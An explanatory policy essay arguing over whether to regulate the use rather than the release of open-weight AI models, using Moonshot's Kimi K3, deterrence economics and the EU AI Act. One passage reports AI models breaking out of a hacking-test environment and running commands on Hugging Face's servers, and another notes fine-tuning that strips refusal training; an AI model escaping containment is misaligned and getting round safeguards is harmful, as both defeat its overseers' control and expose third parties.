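# Regulating the deployment and use of AI models instead of the release of their weights

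## Open weights and the argument for regulating use

Use-based regulation of artificial intelligence makes rules for what people and organisations do with AI models and leaves the building and publishing of the models alone. It matters most for open-weight models, which anyone may download, run and modify. When a company in one country publishes such a model, people in every other country can download it the same day. Their governments have no say in the release and cannot undo it, but they keep authority over the people and businesses on their own territory. Supporters of use-based law think this authority is enough, or at least that nothing better is available.

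### What a download contains

The weights of a model are the numbers it learns in training, which determine how much each part of an input counts towards the output. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) explain in *Beyond the Binary* that weights are very expensive to produce but cost almost nothing to copy. Anyone who has them can run the model with a free program that passes text through the numbers and a computer with enough fast memory to hold them all.

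Kimi K3 is a good example because its launch and the release of its weights fell on different days. Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, announced the model on 16 July 2026 and at first offered it only through its own apps and its API (an interface through which a customer's software sends requests to a model on the company's servers). Demand soon outran Moonshot's computing capacity, and Krywko (2026) reported in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that the company stopped taking new subscriptions within days. It could do that because nobody else had the weights. On 27 July, Moonshot put the weights on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted the same day that the files came to 1.56 terabytes and that seven providers were already selling access to K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's own price.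 Among American hardware firms, NVIDIA hosts K3 as a trial service, and Dell carries the model card of Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* alongside the Dell server that can run it.

Moonshot AI conceded in its announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), that the model trailed the strongest closed models of the time, whose developers do not release the weights. The gap is small. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calculated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the closed frontier by an average of four months since January. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that Moonshot had published the weights of a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, by early November.

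### Who can run it

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, or individual weights. It uses only 104 billion of them for each fragment of text, because a routing step picks 16 of 896 specialised blocks. This saves calculation but not much memory, since the next fragment may need different blocks and all of them have to be available. No home computer has nearly enough memory. According to the cloud company Hyperstack, the official minimum is one server with eight NVIDIA B300 processors. Moonshot recommends 64 or more processors for serving the model efficiently.

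Runpod, a second cloud company, lists a suitable eight-processor server for rental at $71.92 an hour, plus about $100 a month for storage. The download takes 20 to 30 minutes and the start-up about 30 more, so anyone with a credit card can have a copy of K3 running in roughly an hour. Using it for eight hours costs about $575, which a company or a criminal gang could easily pay, though it is a lot for a hobby.

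Smaller models don't need a rented server. In 2025 Epoch AI found that one gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run open models that matched the world's best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. Longterm Wiki's summary of that finding puts the limit for such a card at about 40 billion parameters, a seventieth of K3's size, and names Alibaba's Qwen3 32B as a model that fits. Epoch AI cautions that the real lag may be somewhat longer, because developers more often tune small models to do well on particular benchmarks.

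The difference in hardware matters to a regulator because it affects whether a company is involved. A person who rents a server has an account and a payment record with a company, while a person who uses their own gaming card has neither. Private local use means running a model on one's own equipment for oneself, with no company in between that sees the activity. In 2026, K3's size pushes most of its users towards businesses that a government can find. If Epoch AI's trend holds, that protection lasts about a year for any given level of ability.

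### Why nobody can take it back

When a developer offers a model only as a service, every request passes through its machines, so the developer can read requests, close accounts, repair faults or retire the model. It receives no information from downloaded copies. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that, as a result, nobody can monitor such models centrally, and researchers struggle even to track where they spread and what people do with them. Taking Moonshot AI's K3 off Hugging Face would stop downloads from that page but leave every existing copy in place. Anyone with a copy could then legally upload the files elsewhere, because the licence lets "any person" copy, publish and distribute them free of charge.

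People who have a model's weights can also undo the developer's safety measures. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, but fine-tuning (further training that changes a finished model's behaviour, usually at a tiny fraction of the original cost) can remove these refusals. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports thousands of text models that people have fine-tuned for this purpose. Licence terms offer little more protection. Özcan and colleagues point to allegations that Chinese military users adopted Meta's open-weight models although Meta's licence explicitly prohibited it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment of the evidence on AI risks, states, "Once released, model weights cannot be recalled."

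### One permissive country decides for all

From these facts follows an argument that troubles anyone who wants to control the release of dangerous models:

1. Weights are ordinary files. Copying them costs almost nothing, and they cross borders like any other download.
2. After publication nobody can recall them, the developer included.
3. A law against publication binds only the developers whom the legislating country can reach.
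4. A model therefore becomes available everywhere as soon as one capable developer, anywhere, wants to publish it and has a government that allows it.
5. So the most permissive of the countries with capable developers decides for all the others.

The first three steps are hard to dispute. The fourth holds for only a few countries, because it requires both a developer with the money and skill to train a strong model and a tolerant government. At present, one such country is enough. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a survey of the debate, observes that China produces the best open-weight models. The Chinese authorities show no sign of embarrassment about this. Two days after K3's launch, the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) presented the model as a local achievement.

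The last step is slightly overstated. A country with strict rules still governs its own developers, and if they lead the field, its rules delay when everyone gets a given ability. Going by Epoch AI's figure, that delay is now around four months, which has some value but is a weak basis for policy.

One response is to get the permissive country to agree to common rules. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) leans toward this approach. It treats misuse of open-weight models as a shared international interest because the risks spread "internationally and irreversibly once weights are released". Its priorities include testing models before release, with testers deliberately retraining them for harm to see how dangerous they can become. All of this requires the cooperation of developers like Moonshot, whereas the other response can proceed without anyone's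 cooperation.

### The reply: govern conduct at home

Supporters of regulating use accept all five steps but deny that they settle very much. The steps show that a country cannot control which models exist on its territory, but not that it has lost control of what people there do with them. Suppose an employer in Lyon downloads K3 and has it sort job applications. France had no influence on Moonshot's decision to publish the model, but the employer has an address, staff, a bank account and a duty to obey the law on hiring, and its obligations under the EU AI Act depend little on where the model came from.

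The idea predates K3, and its advocates developed it against other opponents. In 2023 several researchers, some of them at OpenAI and Google, proposed safety standards and possibly licences for developers of the most advanced models. Jeremy Howard (2023) responded in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* under the heading "Regulate usage, not development", taking up a proposal by the policy analyst Alex Engler. Howard feared that licensing would give a few companies the full power of the technology and everyone else only limited access to it. Howard preferred liability for whoever does the harm, and disclosure when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure. In a later statement, reproduced by Willison (2024), Howard named healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure as the areas to regulate.

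In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, Matt Perault (2025) argued to American state legislators that governments have long regulated technology "based on how it's used, not how it's made". Congress put no duties on the protocols underneath the internet, and the law punishes people who hit others with hammers but has no special rules for making them. Perault was writing for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in technology start-ups, and much of the essay is about sparing start-ups the cost of compliance. The slogan has since spread beyond investors. In February 2026, the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum ran an essay titled "Don't Regulate AI Models. Regulate AI Use".

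Foreign models became central to the debate only with the launch of Kimi K3. Kristian Stout wrote *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) a week after the launch, when American officials were threatening its developer, Moonshot, with sanctions for allegedly copying the abilities of an Anthropic model. Stout opposed export controls or bans on open models and proposed instead to "Police the API, Not the Model" by putting responsibility on the firms that provide access, since they can see accounts, payments and patterns of queries long before a regulator can.

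Howard and Perault argued that their own governments, which could burden developers at home, should not do so. A country facing a foreign model that is already public has no such choice, so the worry about crushing start-ups is barely relevant to it. It needs to know whether use-based law works, which was not the main thing Howard and Perault set out to prove. Their essays conflate three claims that need separate support.

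The argument for regulating use holds that use is where harm occurs. Howard writes that a model takes in numbers and returns numbers, and does nothing until someone connects it to something. For most harms this is true, almost by definition. Howard also concludes that "developing a model cannot be a harmful activity", but an incident from July 2026, which Stout recounts, calls that into question. During an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment and ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI had not yet given anything to a customer. One can call the test a "use", but then use begins during development, and the distinction between regulating use and regulating development disappears. The place where harm occurs also does not determine when a government should step in. Howard accepts this for biology, suggesting that society might have to secure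 benchtop DNA printers in advance rather than wait for someone to misuse one.

Whether the law can be enforced against use is a separate, empirical question. Perault argues that it can because fraud, discrimination and other such conduct are already illegal and "there are no exceptions in the law for AI". This shows that the rules exist, but not that anyone will find the offender. Perault partly concedes this by asking for technical training for prosecutors and better sharing of information between agencies. Perault's examples are also relatively easy cases, because fraud, violations of civil rights and the sharing of intimate images without consent all have a victim who may notice and complain, as does a hammer attack. When a person makes illegal material at home and keeps it there, there may be nobody to call the police. For the very largest harms, the question is whether fear of punishment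 stops people beforehand. Stout's proposal addresses part of the problem by relying on companies that can monitor use. This works for the seven providers that sold K3 through OpenRouter on the first day, but not where a user runs the weights without a provider.

The claim that release controls fail anyway is the best supported of the three, at least for foreign weights that have already been published. Stout describes the files as "infinitely replicable at nearly zero marginal cost" and reviews the American legal tools for restricting them. Placing Moonshot on the Entity List, a register of parties to whom American firms may not freely export, would not stop an American from downloading K3. Export rules generally leave out freely published software, and the statute behind many sanctions exempts informational materials. Courts relied on that exemption when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions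 on TikTok. Howard argues more broadly that even closed models will get out, through theft, bribery or rivals with $100 million to spend. That claim has held up less well, because the best closed models have kept a lead over the open ones, which they could not do if their weights leaked promptly.

Even if release controls fail, use controls might fail too, leaving a country with no effective controls of either kind. Advocates of regulating use therefore have to show that it would work, as well as that the release of weights cannot be controlled.

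Some critics of regulating models also doubt that regulating uses is enough. In an essay for the Carnegie Endowment (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that both approaches may miss the most distinctive risks of frontier AI, and that the law should regulate large developers as companies, much as it regulates banks and insurers. This is a serious option for American lawmakers overseeing American developers, but a foreign government concerned about a company in Beijing would face the same limits on its jurisdiction as it would with a ban on release.

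### Where law can still act

*Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) recommends that regulators consider the entire chain of risk for a given use, not only the AI system. For an open-weight model from abroad, that chain has five points where a government can still act after release.

| Point | Who stands there, with K3 as the example | What a government can do |
|---|---|---|
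| Importing business | A firm that brings the model to the national market in a product of its own, such as Dell with its servers | Set conditions for sale, or forbid the offer |
| Intermediary | Hugging Face, which stores the files; Runpod and Hyperstack, which rent out servers; NVIDIA and the OpenRouter providers, which run the model for others; also app stores, search engines and payment firms | Demand removal, customer checks or a watch for abuse |
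| Organisation using the model | An employer, bank, hospital or public office that puts K3 to work in its own operations | Require records, audits and human review; fine breaches |
| Individual user | A person with a rented server, or with a smaller model on a gaming card | Forbid particular acts, such as making certain images |
| The harmful act | Whoever commits the fraud, the break-in or the attack, with AI or without | Investigate, prosecute, award damages |

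One company can occupy two of these points, and in practice importers and intermediaries overlap a good deal. The points also differ in how many people are at each and how much those people have to lose. A country may have a few dozen firms that import or host a model like K3, many thousands of organisations that use one, and millions of people who could. The importing and hosting firms keep records and want to stay in business. With individual users, an authority often learns who was involved only after something has gone wrong.

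Moonshot's licence for K3 follows the same pattern. A company that sells access to the model, and whose group takes in more than $20 million over twelve months, must sign a separate agreement before using K3 commercially. Very large commercial products must display the model's name. Neither condition applies to internal use, where nothing reaches a third party. Moonshot's motive is presumably commercial, but although it owns the copyright and could legally have asked for more, it imposed these conditions only on businesses large enough for it to find.

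The way a model reaches its user determines how many of the five points a government can use. When an insurer buys a K3-based product from a local supplier that runs it on a rented server, all of the first three points are involved, and each of those companies can respond to a regulator. When someone downloads a 32-billion-parameter model to a gaming computer, the only intermediary is the download site, and it is involved only during the transfer. After that, the government can use only the last two points, the user and the act.

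## When the threat of punishment can replace control of the tool

A government that cannot stop people from having a model can still threaten them with penalties for misusing it. Economists and criminologists have studied such threats for decades, mostly in cases of burglary, pollution and road accidents. Their results help predict which users of a downloaded model a law is likely to restrain.

### Becker's condition

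In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), the economist Gary Becker treated offending as a choice like any other. A person commits an offence if they expect more from it than from other uses of their time and resources. Let Y be what the offence brings in, counting satisfaction as well as money, p the probability of conviction, and f the penalty converted into money. For prison, that means lost earnings plus whatever the person would pay to keep their freedom. The offender's expected utility is then

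p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where U measures how much the offender values a given sum. For someone indifferent to risk, this reduces to Y − pf. If G is the amount by which the offence beats the best lawful alternative, the threat deters when

p × f > G

The three cases below use invented numbers.

| Invented case | Gain (G) | Chance of conviction (p) | Penalty (f) | Expected penalty (p × f) | Deterred? |
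|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company skips a compulsory human review of job applications that a model has sorted | €200,000 | 20% | €3 million | €600,000 | Yes |
| A fraudster abroad writes scam messages with a downloaded model | €50,000 | 0.5% | €1 million, mostly the cost of prison | €5,000 | No |
| An attacker is willing to die | Worth more to them than their life | 90% | Close to nothing, as they expect to be dead | Close to nothing | No |

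The company's case has a lot of slack. The authority could miss nine such companies in ten and the threat would still be large enough. To deter the fraudster, the state would have to raise the chance of conviction above 5%, more than ten times its present level, or find a penalty worth more than €10 million to someone who may own very little. With the attacker, no chance of conviction is high enough, because p cannot exceed 100%. Police can still arrest such a person during the preparations, but that is prevention by force and doesn't depend on fear. (Fear may have some effect even here, since a person ready to die in a successful attack may dread twenty years in prison for a failed one.)

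A capable model can also raise G, for example by letting the fraudster hold conversations with ten times as many victims. If p and f stay the same, the existing threat may no longer be enough to deter the fraud.

Few people do this arithmetic before breaking a law. Becker denied that the theory assumes perfect knowledge or lightning-fast calculation, and he included a separate variable for a person's willingness to commit an illegal act, which education might reduce. Plenty of companies would carry out the human review because the law requires it, so the condition matters for those that would consider skipping the review.

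### Why harsher penalties don't make up for weak detection

Since only the product of p and f matters in the simple version, a state could apparently save money by catching half as many offenders and punishing them twice as hard. Catching and convicting offenders takes police officers, judges and juries. In 1965, American authorities spent about $500 for each reported case of seven major felonies and about $2,000 for each arrest. Becker concluded that if offenders are indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy makes the chance of conviction almost zero and the penalty extremely high. He thought this might explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries punished harshly but convicted few offenders.

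Legislators worried about private users of open-weight models face the same temptation to raise the maximum sentence, which takes one amendment, instead of funding the staff needed every year to find those users.

The evidence suggests that relying on severe punishment, the cheap option, works badly. Becker noted a common view among people with judicial experience that the probability of punishment matters more than its size, and early estimates for the seven felonies, based on differences between American states, pointed the same way. *Deterrence*, a 2017 chapter by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, who has reviewed this research several times, concludes more narrowly that the certainty of apprehension deters crime, not the severity of the punishment that follows. According to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Deterrence Is Based on Certainty of Apprehension, Not Severity of Punishment*,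 the chapter covers scholarship since the 1960s and five leading studies from the preceding two decades. It found the evidence for certainty "far more convincing and consistent than for the severity of punishment".

Nagin's refinement weakens the case for laws on private local use, because apprehension requires someone to notice the offence and connect it to a person. *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), from the US Justice Department's National Institute of Justice, calls the certainty of being caught "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment". A summary of that bulletin adds that even draconian punishment deters poorly when criminals think they are unlikely to be caught.

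These sources are less independent than they look, because the bulletin draws on an earlier essay by Nagin. *Economics of Criminal Behaviour*, an older survey by other scholars, offers separate support. Most of the regression studies it covers, which use data ranging from whole states down to campuses and individuals, found that the probability of punishment deters and that severity deters less. Tyler (2025), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, ranked the likelihood of punishment first among deterrents, its speed second and its severity last. Tyler also reports that people's estimates of the risk "often, although not always" have a significant influence on how frequently they break rules.

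Becker's seven felonies range from homicide to car theft, so applying the result to AI requires some extrapolation. Car owners report thefts to the police, but often nobody reports the private, local use of an AI model, and the user probably knows this. If harsher punishment can't make up for a low chance of capture among car thieves, there is little reason to think it would among people who use AI models privately.

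### Shavell's four tests

Becker's condition does not settle when the law should step in. It can wait for harm and make the wrongdoer pay, which lawyers call liability, or it can set safety rules beforehand and punish a breach even if nobody gets hurt. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, a paper that the *Journal of Legal Studies* published the following year, compares the two methods by four tests:

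1. **Knowledge.** Who understands the risk better, the party creating it or a public authority? Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the party, so it works well when the party knows more. Safety rules need an authority that knows what to require.
2. **Ability to pay.** Could the wrongdoer pay for all the harm? If not, the prospect of paying is too weak an incentive.
3. **Escape from suit.** Might the wrongdoer never face a claim, because victims don't notice the harm or cannot tell who caused it?
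4. **Running costs.** What does each system cost to operate?

Shavell concludes that societies have broadly chosen sensibly. They handle typical accidents mainly through liability and directly constrain activities that pose serious hazards to health or the environment.

The fourth test is less simple than it sounds. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, cites estimates that legal and related costs consume a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. But these costs arise only after harm, while a regulator generally has to pay for supervision whether or not anything goes wrong. For this reason, *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts*, a chapter in a 1994 volume from the US National Academy of Engineering, finds liability more effective for very improbable events, but regulation preferable where the companies causing injuries are too poor to pay. When an event is both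 improbable and ruinous, ability to pay should decide between them, because a cheap claims system achieves little if the defendant could never cover the claim.

The employer in Lyon that sorts applications with Kimi K3 does fairly well on these tests. It knows its own hiring process better than a ministry does, and it probably has the money to compensate a rejected applicant. But it could escape a lawsuit, because applicants may never learn that the employer used a model to reject them, let alone that the rejection was unlawful. Requiring the employer to inform applicants and keep records would help.

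Such a duty is regulation in Shavell's sense, because it applies before anyone suffers harm, but it is also use-based law, because it applies to hiring. Regulating use can therefore include much more than punishing past harm. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) gives a reason to combine regulation with liability. Regulators lack knowledge, and some wrongdoers escape suit or cannot pay, so neither method reduces risk to the right level by itself, and using both generally works better. Record-keeping only helps with people whom an inspector can find, however, and a hobbyist with a gaming card will not submit an audit.

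### Wrongdoers who cannot pay

Economists call a wrongdoer who can't afford to pay what a court orders "judgment-proof." The main example in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) is a person with $30,000 who faces liability of $100,000. They can lose only what they own, so they treat this the same as liability of $30,000.

To extend the example with invented figures, suppose the accident has a 10% chance of happening and a $5,000 precaution would prevent it. The precaution is worth taking because the expected harm is $10,000. But the owner's expected loss is only $3,000, so they skip the precaution. Large companies can be in the same position. Shavell imagines an electricity company with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses.

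Insurance could close the gap, but people with few assets have good reason not to buy it. If the person with $30,000 took out full cover, 70% of the premium would pay for liability they would never have had to bear. A negligence rule with a clear standard of care helps somewhat more, because anyone who meets the standard owes nothing. This gives a stronger incentive than strict liability, where the injurer pays regardless of fault. In Shavell's model, the poorest injurers take no care under strict liability, while under negligence some injurers take full precautions even though their assets fall short of the possible harm. A small firm building a product on an open-weight model might respond to a negligence rule, but the poorest injurers still would not.

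Being unable to pay is different from never being found, although legal scholars have often conflated the two. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan propose separating them in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, and the distinction matters when choosing a remedy. Shavell explains that if only a fraction q of wrongdoers face liability, courts can restore the incentive by multiplying damages by 1/q. The hypothetical fraudster had a 0.5% chance of conviction. With the same chance of civil liability, the multiplier would be 200, and a €50,000 fraud would lead to a €10 million judgment. A bank might pay that, but the fraudster could not, so increasing damages to make up for wrongdoers who escape liability leads to the judgment-proof problem.

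Shavell lists four other responses, and open weights create difficulties for each:

- **Vicarious liability** makes a party with some control over the wrongdoer pay instead. A cloud company that rents out the server is a plausible candidate, but Moonshot, which cannot control downloaded copies, is not.
- **Minimum asset requirements** keep people out of a risky activity unless they could pay for the harm. Shavell (2005) analysed these for individuals, who otherwise engage in harmful activities too often and take too little care. A licensing office can apply such a rule to businesses, but a public download page has no way to check a visitor's savings.
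- **Safety regulation** does not depend on the wrongdoer's wealth, though someone has to check that people comply.
- **Criminal liability** threatens people who have no money with prison. That brings back Becker's condition, and with it the need to catch them.

### Knives, cars and explosives

Advocates of use-based law answer that societies already live with dangerous tools. Perault's example was the hammer. Anyone can buy a kitchen knife or a laptop, and the law punishes stabbing and hacking once someone has committed or at least attempted them. The advocates see no reason to treat a downloaded model differently.

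Cars are another common example, but they support the argument less well. Most governments approve car designs, license drivers, require number plates and make owners buy insurance. The last two measures address the weaknesses that Shavell identified, because plates make it harder for drivers to escape claims and insurance pays for serious accidents that drivers couldn't afford themselves. Punishing bad driving works as well as it does partly because of these rules. A downloaded model has no equivalent of a number plate, and no insurer covers the person running it.

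For other tools, governments control access and avoid relying on punishment where they can. In the United States, buyers of most commercial explosives need a federal licence or permit, and laboratories must register before holding listed pathogens such as the anthrax bacterium. Courts also impose strict liability for the use of explosives, as Shavell notes, so control of the tool is combined with rules on its use.

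Dynamite differs from a kitchen knife mainly in how much harm it can do compared with what the user stands to lose. A murderer with a knife may kill one person or several, and a long prison sentence is at least on a comparable scale. Someone who releases a pathogen might kill thousands, yet the state can still take away only one person's liberty or life. Stabbings are also easier to detect because most happen face to face, while an infection can spread for days before a doctor recognises it, and punishment then comes too late for the victims. Lawful demand matters too, because nearly every household needs a knife and licensing knives would burden millions of people to stop a few, whereas only a small number of businesses and laboratories need explosives or anthrax.

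Open-weight models share features with both groups. Like computers, they have a very large number of harmless users, which is a strong argument for regulating use. But for a few users and purposes, the possible harm may be closer to that of a pathogen. The employer in Lyon, the fraudster and the attacker can all use the same K3 files, so no single classification of the model would suit all three.

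Explosives are also easier to control than models, regardless of how dangerous each is. They come from factories, take up space and are gone after one use, so a government can count them and guard the stores. It cannot do that with files that anyone can copy. A model could therefore be dangerous enough to justify the controls on explosives even if those controls would not work. Regulating physical ingredients and equipment may work better, as with Howard's exception for benchtop DNA printers. Printers are manufactured, sold and delivered to an address, so a government can regulate their sale even when it has no influence over the model a buyer uses to decide what to print.

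## A European company running a foreign model under the EU AI Act

Regulating use is most likely to work when the users are companies. The most far-reaching law that applies to them is the European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024 and whose duties start in stages. Most of these duties depend on what a company does with AI, but one chapter covers the developers of general-purpose models, wherever in the world they are. A Chinese open-weight model tests both the rules on use and the rules for developers.

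A hypothetical recruitment firm in Hamburg downloads Moonshot's Kimi K3 to a rented server, fine-tunes it on past applications and uses it to rank applicants for its clients' vacancies. A second hypothetical company, a software maker in Munich, builds a ranking tool on the same model and sells it to other firms. Neither company has dealt with Moonshot beyond accepting the licence that came with the files.

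### Roles and dates

The Act distinguishes models, such as K3's weights, from systems. Once the Hamburg firm adds instructions, a screen for its recruiters and a connection to its applicant files, it has an AI system, and different articles apply. The provider of a model or system is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the market under their own name. Putting a system into service under their own name also makes them its provider, even if the only user is the company that built it. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers* defines a deployer as anyone who uses a system under their own authority, except in a personal non-professional activity.

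The Act's strictest duties for AI systems apply to high-risk ones, which serve sensitive purposes listed in Annex III. These purposes include CV screening and interview scoring, according to *EU AI Act Article 26 Deployer Obligations and What Enterprises Must Do*, a guide by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy. The Act exempts some listed systems that do only narrow or preparatory work, but never those that profile people, such as systems that rank job applicants.

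| Article | Recruitment firm in Hamburg | Software company in Munich | Moonshot in Beijing | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (banned practices) | May not use them | May not sell systems for them | Same, for its own apps | February 2025; two more bans from 2 December 2026 |
| 16 and 25 (providers of high-risk systems) | Full duties, because it built its own system | Full duties | Must agree in writing to help companies that build on its model | 2 December 2027 |
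| 26 (deployers of high-risk systems) | Oversight, logs, telling applicants | Only if it uses the tool itself | None | 2 December 2027 |
| 50 (transparency) | If it adds a chatbot or generates text | Same | Same, for its own apps | 2 August 2026 |
| 53 and 54 (all general-purpose models) | None | None | Documents, copyright policy, training summary, EU representative | 2 August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
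| 55 (models with systemic risk) | None | None | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | Same |

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. According to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), the EU published an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 24 July. It postponed the duties for recruitment and the other Annex III purposes by 16 months. The developers' duties and the transparency rules did not change, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog. So for now Moonshot has more duties under the Act than the Hamburg firm does, even though the Act is harder to enforce against Moonshot.

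### What the recruitment firm has to do

The Hamburg firm built the system and also uses it, so it is both provider and deployer. As a provider, it will have to manage the system's risks, check its training data for bias, write technical documentation, make human oversight possible and ensure the system logs its operation. It must then assess whether the system meets these requirements. For recruitment systems, the Act leaves this assessment to the provider, without an outside inspector. The firm must also register the system in an EU database.

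Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*, deployers must follow the provider's instructions for use, which the Hamburg firm will have written for itself. The firm must also put a competent person in charge of oversight and keep the logs for at least six months. Under the European Commission's edition of *Article 26*, an employer must tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace. Applicants are not yet workers, but Taylor Wessing lists a separate duty to inform people when a high-risk system plays a part in decisions about them.

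That duty would help rejected applicants to sue, but it depends on the firm's honesty. A firm that ignores the rest of the Act is unlikely to inform applicants, so an authority would more probably learn of the violation from an employee or a competitor.

The firm would have fewer duties if it bought the Munich company's tool and used it as sold, because it would then be only a deployer. But it could easily become a provider again under *Article 25* of the Act, by putting its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or changing the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. A firm that buys a general chatbot for writing emails and then uses it to screen CVs has changed the chatbot's purpose in this way, perhaps without management noticing. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels think tank, says operators need to anticipate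 when such a change will bring new duties.

Until December 2027, the firm mainly has to follow the bans and the transparency rules. Article 5 bans, among other things, systems that infer people's emotions at work, and the Commission applies this to job interviews too. If the firm adds a chatbot that interviews applicants, it must already tell them that they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. Data protection law and German anti-discrimination law also apply today, whatever software ranks the applicants. Article 111 exempts most high-risk systems that are already in service when the new duties begin, until their design changes significantly. This gives the firm a reason to launch its tool early.

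The maximum fines look large, but they are lower for small companies. Under Article 99, a breach of the high-risk duties carries a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, and a banned practice up to €35 million or 7%. The limit is the higher of the two figures for large companies and the lower for small and medium-sized ones. If the Hamburg firm has a turnover of €5 million, its maximum fine for neglecting the high-risk duties is €150,000. With a 20% chance of getting caught, its expected fine under Becker's formula is €30,000, which may well be less than the cost of compliance. In that case, the incentive to comply would have to come from the threat of losing clients, paying damages or having to switch the system off.

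None of these duties depends on K3's origin, so supporters of regulating use are right about this case, at least on paper.

### What the seller of a ranking tool needs from the developer

The Munich company has the same provider duties as the Hamburg firm. These duties matter more with each customer it adds, but they don't take more effort to meet. This is convenient for an authority, because one inspection in Munich can improve the tool that hundreds of employers use, and a seller is easy to find because it has to advertise.

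Technical documentation for a high-risk system should cover the model inside it, but the Munich company knows little about how Moonshot trained K3. Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its components to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs. The article exempts people who publish free and open-source components, but it expressly excludes general-purpose models from that exemption. Moonshot would thus have to sign an agreement with a company it may never have heard of. A large cloud provider could probably get such an agreement, but a ten-person start-up in Munich might not even get a reply.

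If the Munich company sells a general chatbot and a customer turns it into a high-risk system, the customer becomes the provider, but the Munich company must hand over documentation, disclose known failures and give access for testing. Article 25 lifts this duty if the seller has clearly specified that customers may not convert the product to high-risk use. A sensible seller of general products will put that restriction in its terms, and its customers will then have to comply without its help.

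If Moonshot withholds information, the Munich company can complain to the AI Office, the department of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes a channel for such complaints and a tool for whistleblowers. A complaint may lead to a fine for Moonshot, but the Munich company would still lack the withheld information.

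### How the Act covers a developer in Beijing

Article 2 applies the Act to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the Union market, whether the provider is in the Union or a third country (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Moonshot could be covered even if it sold nothing to the firm in Hamburg, because the Act defines making a model available as supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, whether for payment or free of charge. The recitals name direct download as one way to make a model available.

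The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count a model's first upload to a public hub, for direct download on the Union market, as placing it on the market. The developer that uploads the model is the provider, so the duties for K3 belong to Moonshot rather than to Hugging Face, which hosts the files. Moonshot would struggle to argue that it had no commercial purpose, since it sells subscriptions and API access to the same model. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them.

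Article 53 requires the provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give documentation to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Article 54 also requires providers outside the Union to appoint a representative in it. Providers of models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. K3's weights were released on 27 July 2026, so its provider's duties applied immediately, and the Commission could enforce them six days later.

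#### What the open-source exemption removes

Developers of free and open-source models do not need either set of documentation or an EU representative, but they still need the copyright policy and the training summary. The guidelines justify the difference on the grounds that published weights and architecture details already make a model fairly transparent, but do not show which books, articles or images it was trained on.

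The exemption requires a licence under which anyone may obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. The guidelines rule out licences that require a separate commercial agreement for particular uses, or that charge users above a certain scale. K3's licence requires such an agreement from large companies that sell access to the model, so it doesn't seem to qualify. This clause protects Moonshot's income from big cloud companies, but it probably loses the exemption for everyone. The requirement to display the model's name is less of a problem, because the guidelines allow attribution conditions.

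#### Why it lapses for the most capable models

A better licence would not help Moonshot if K3 is a model with systemic risk, the Act's term for risks specific to the most advanced models that can significantly affect the Union market. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group when its training took more than 10^25 operations. For large language models, the guidelines estimate the training computation as

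C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in the training data. The formula is for models that use all their parameters for every token. K3 uses 104 billion at a time, and with that figure it crosses the line at about 16 trillion tokens. The guidelines' own examples include models with fewer than 2 billion parameters that developers trained on 36 trillion. At 36 trillion tokens K3 would come to 2.2 × 10^25 operations, more than twice the threshold. It is therefore very likely a model with systemic risk, although the calculation assumes the amount of data.

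The provider of such a model must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model meets the threshold. Article 55 requires the provider to test the model, including with adversarial attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. The provider may contest the classification by arguing that the model is less capable than its training computation suggests, but not by citing its safeguards, because the Commission counts those as a way of meeting the duties.

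The exemption no longer applies here because the reason for it no longer holds. Openness can substitute for documentation, since outsiders can examine the weights, but it doesn't reduce the danger of a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and it removes the developer's ability to correct a mistake. The duty to protect the weights against theft makes sense in the weeks or months before publication, though it is odd for a model that anyone may download.

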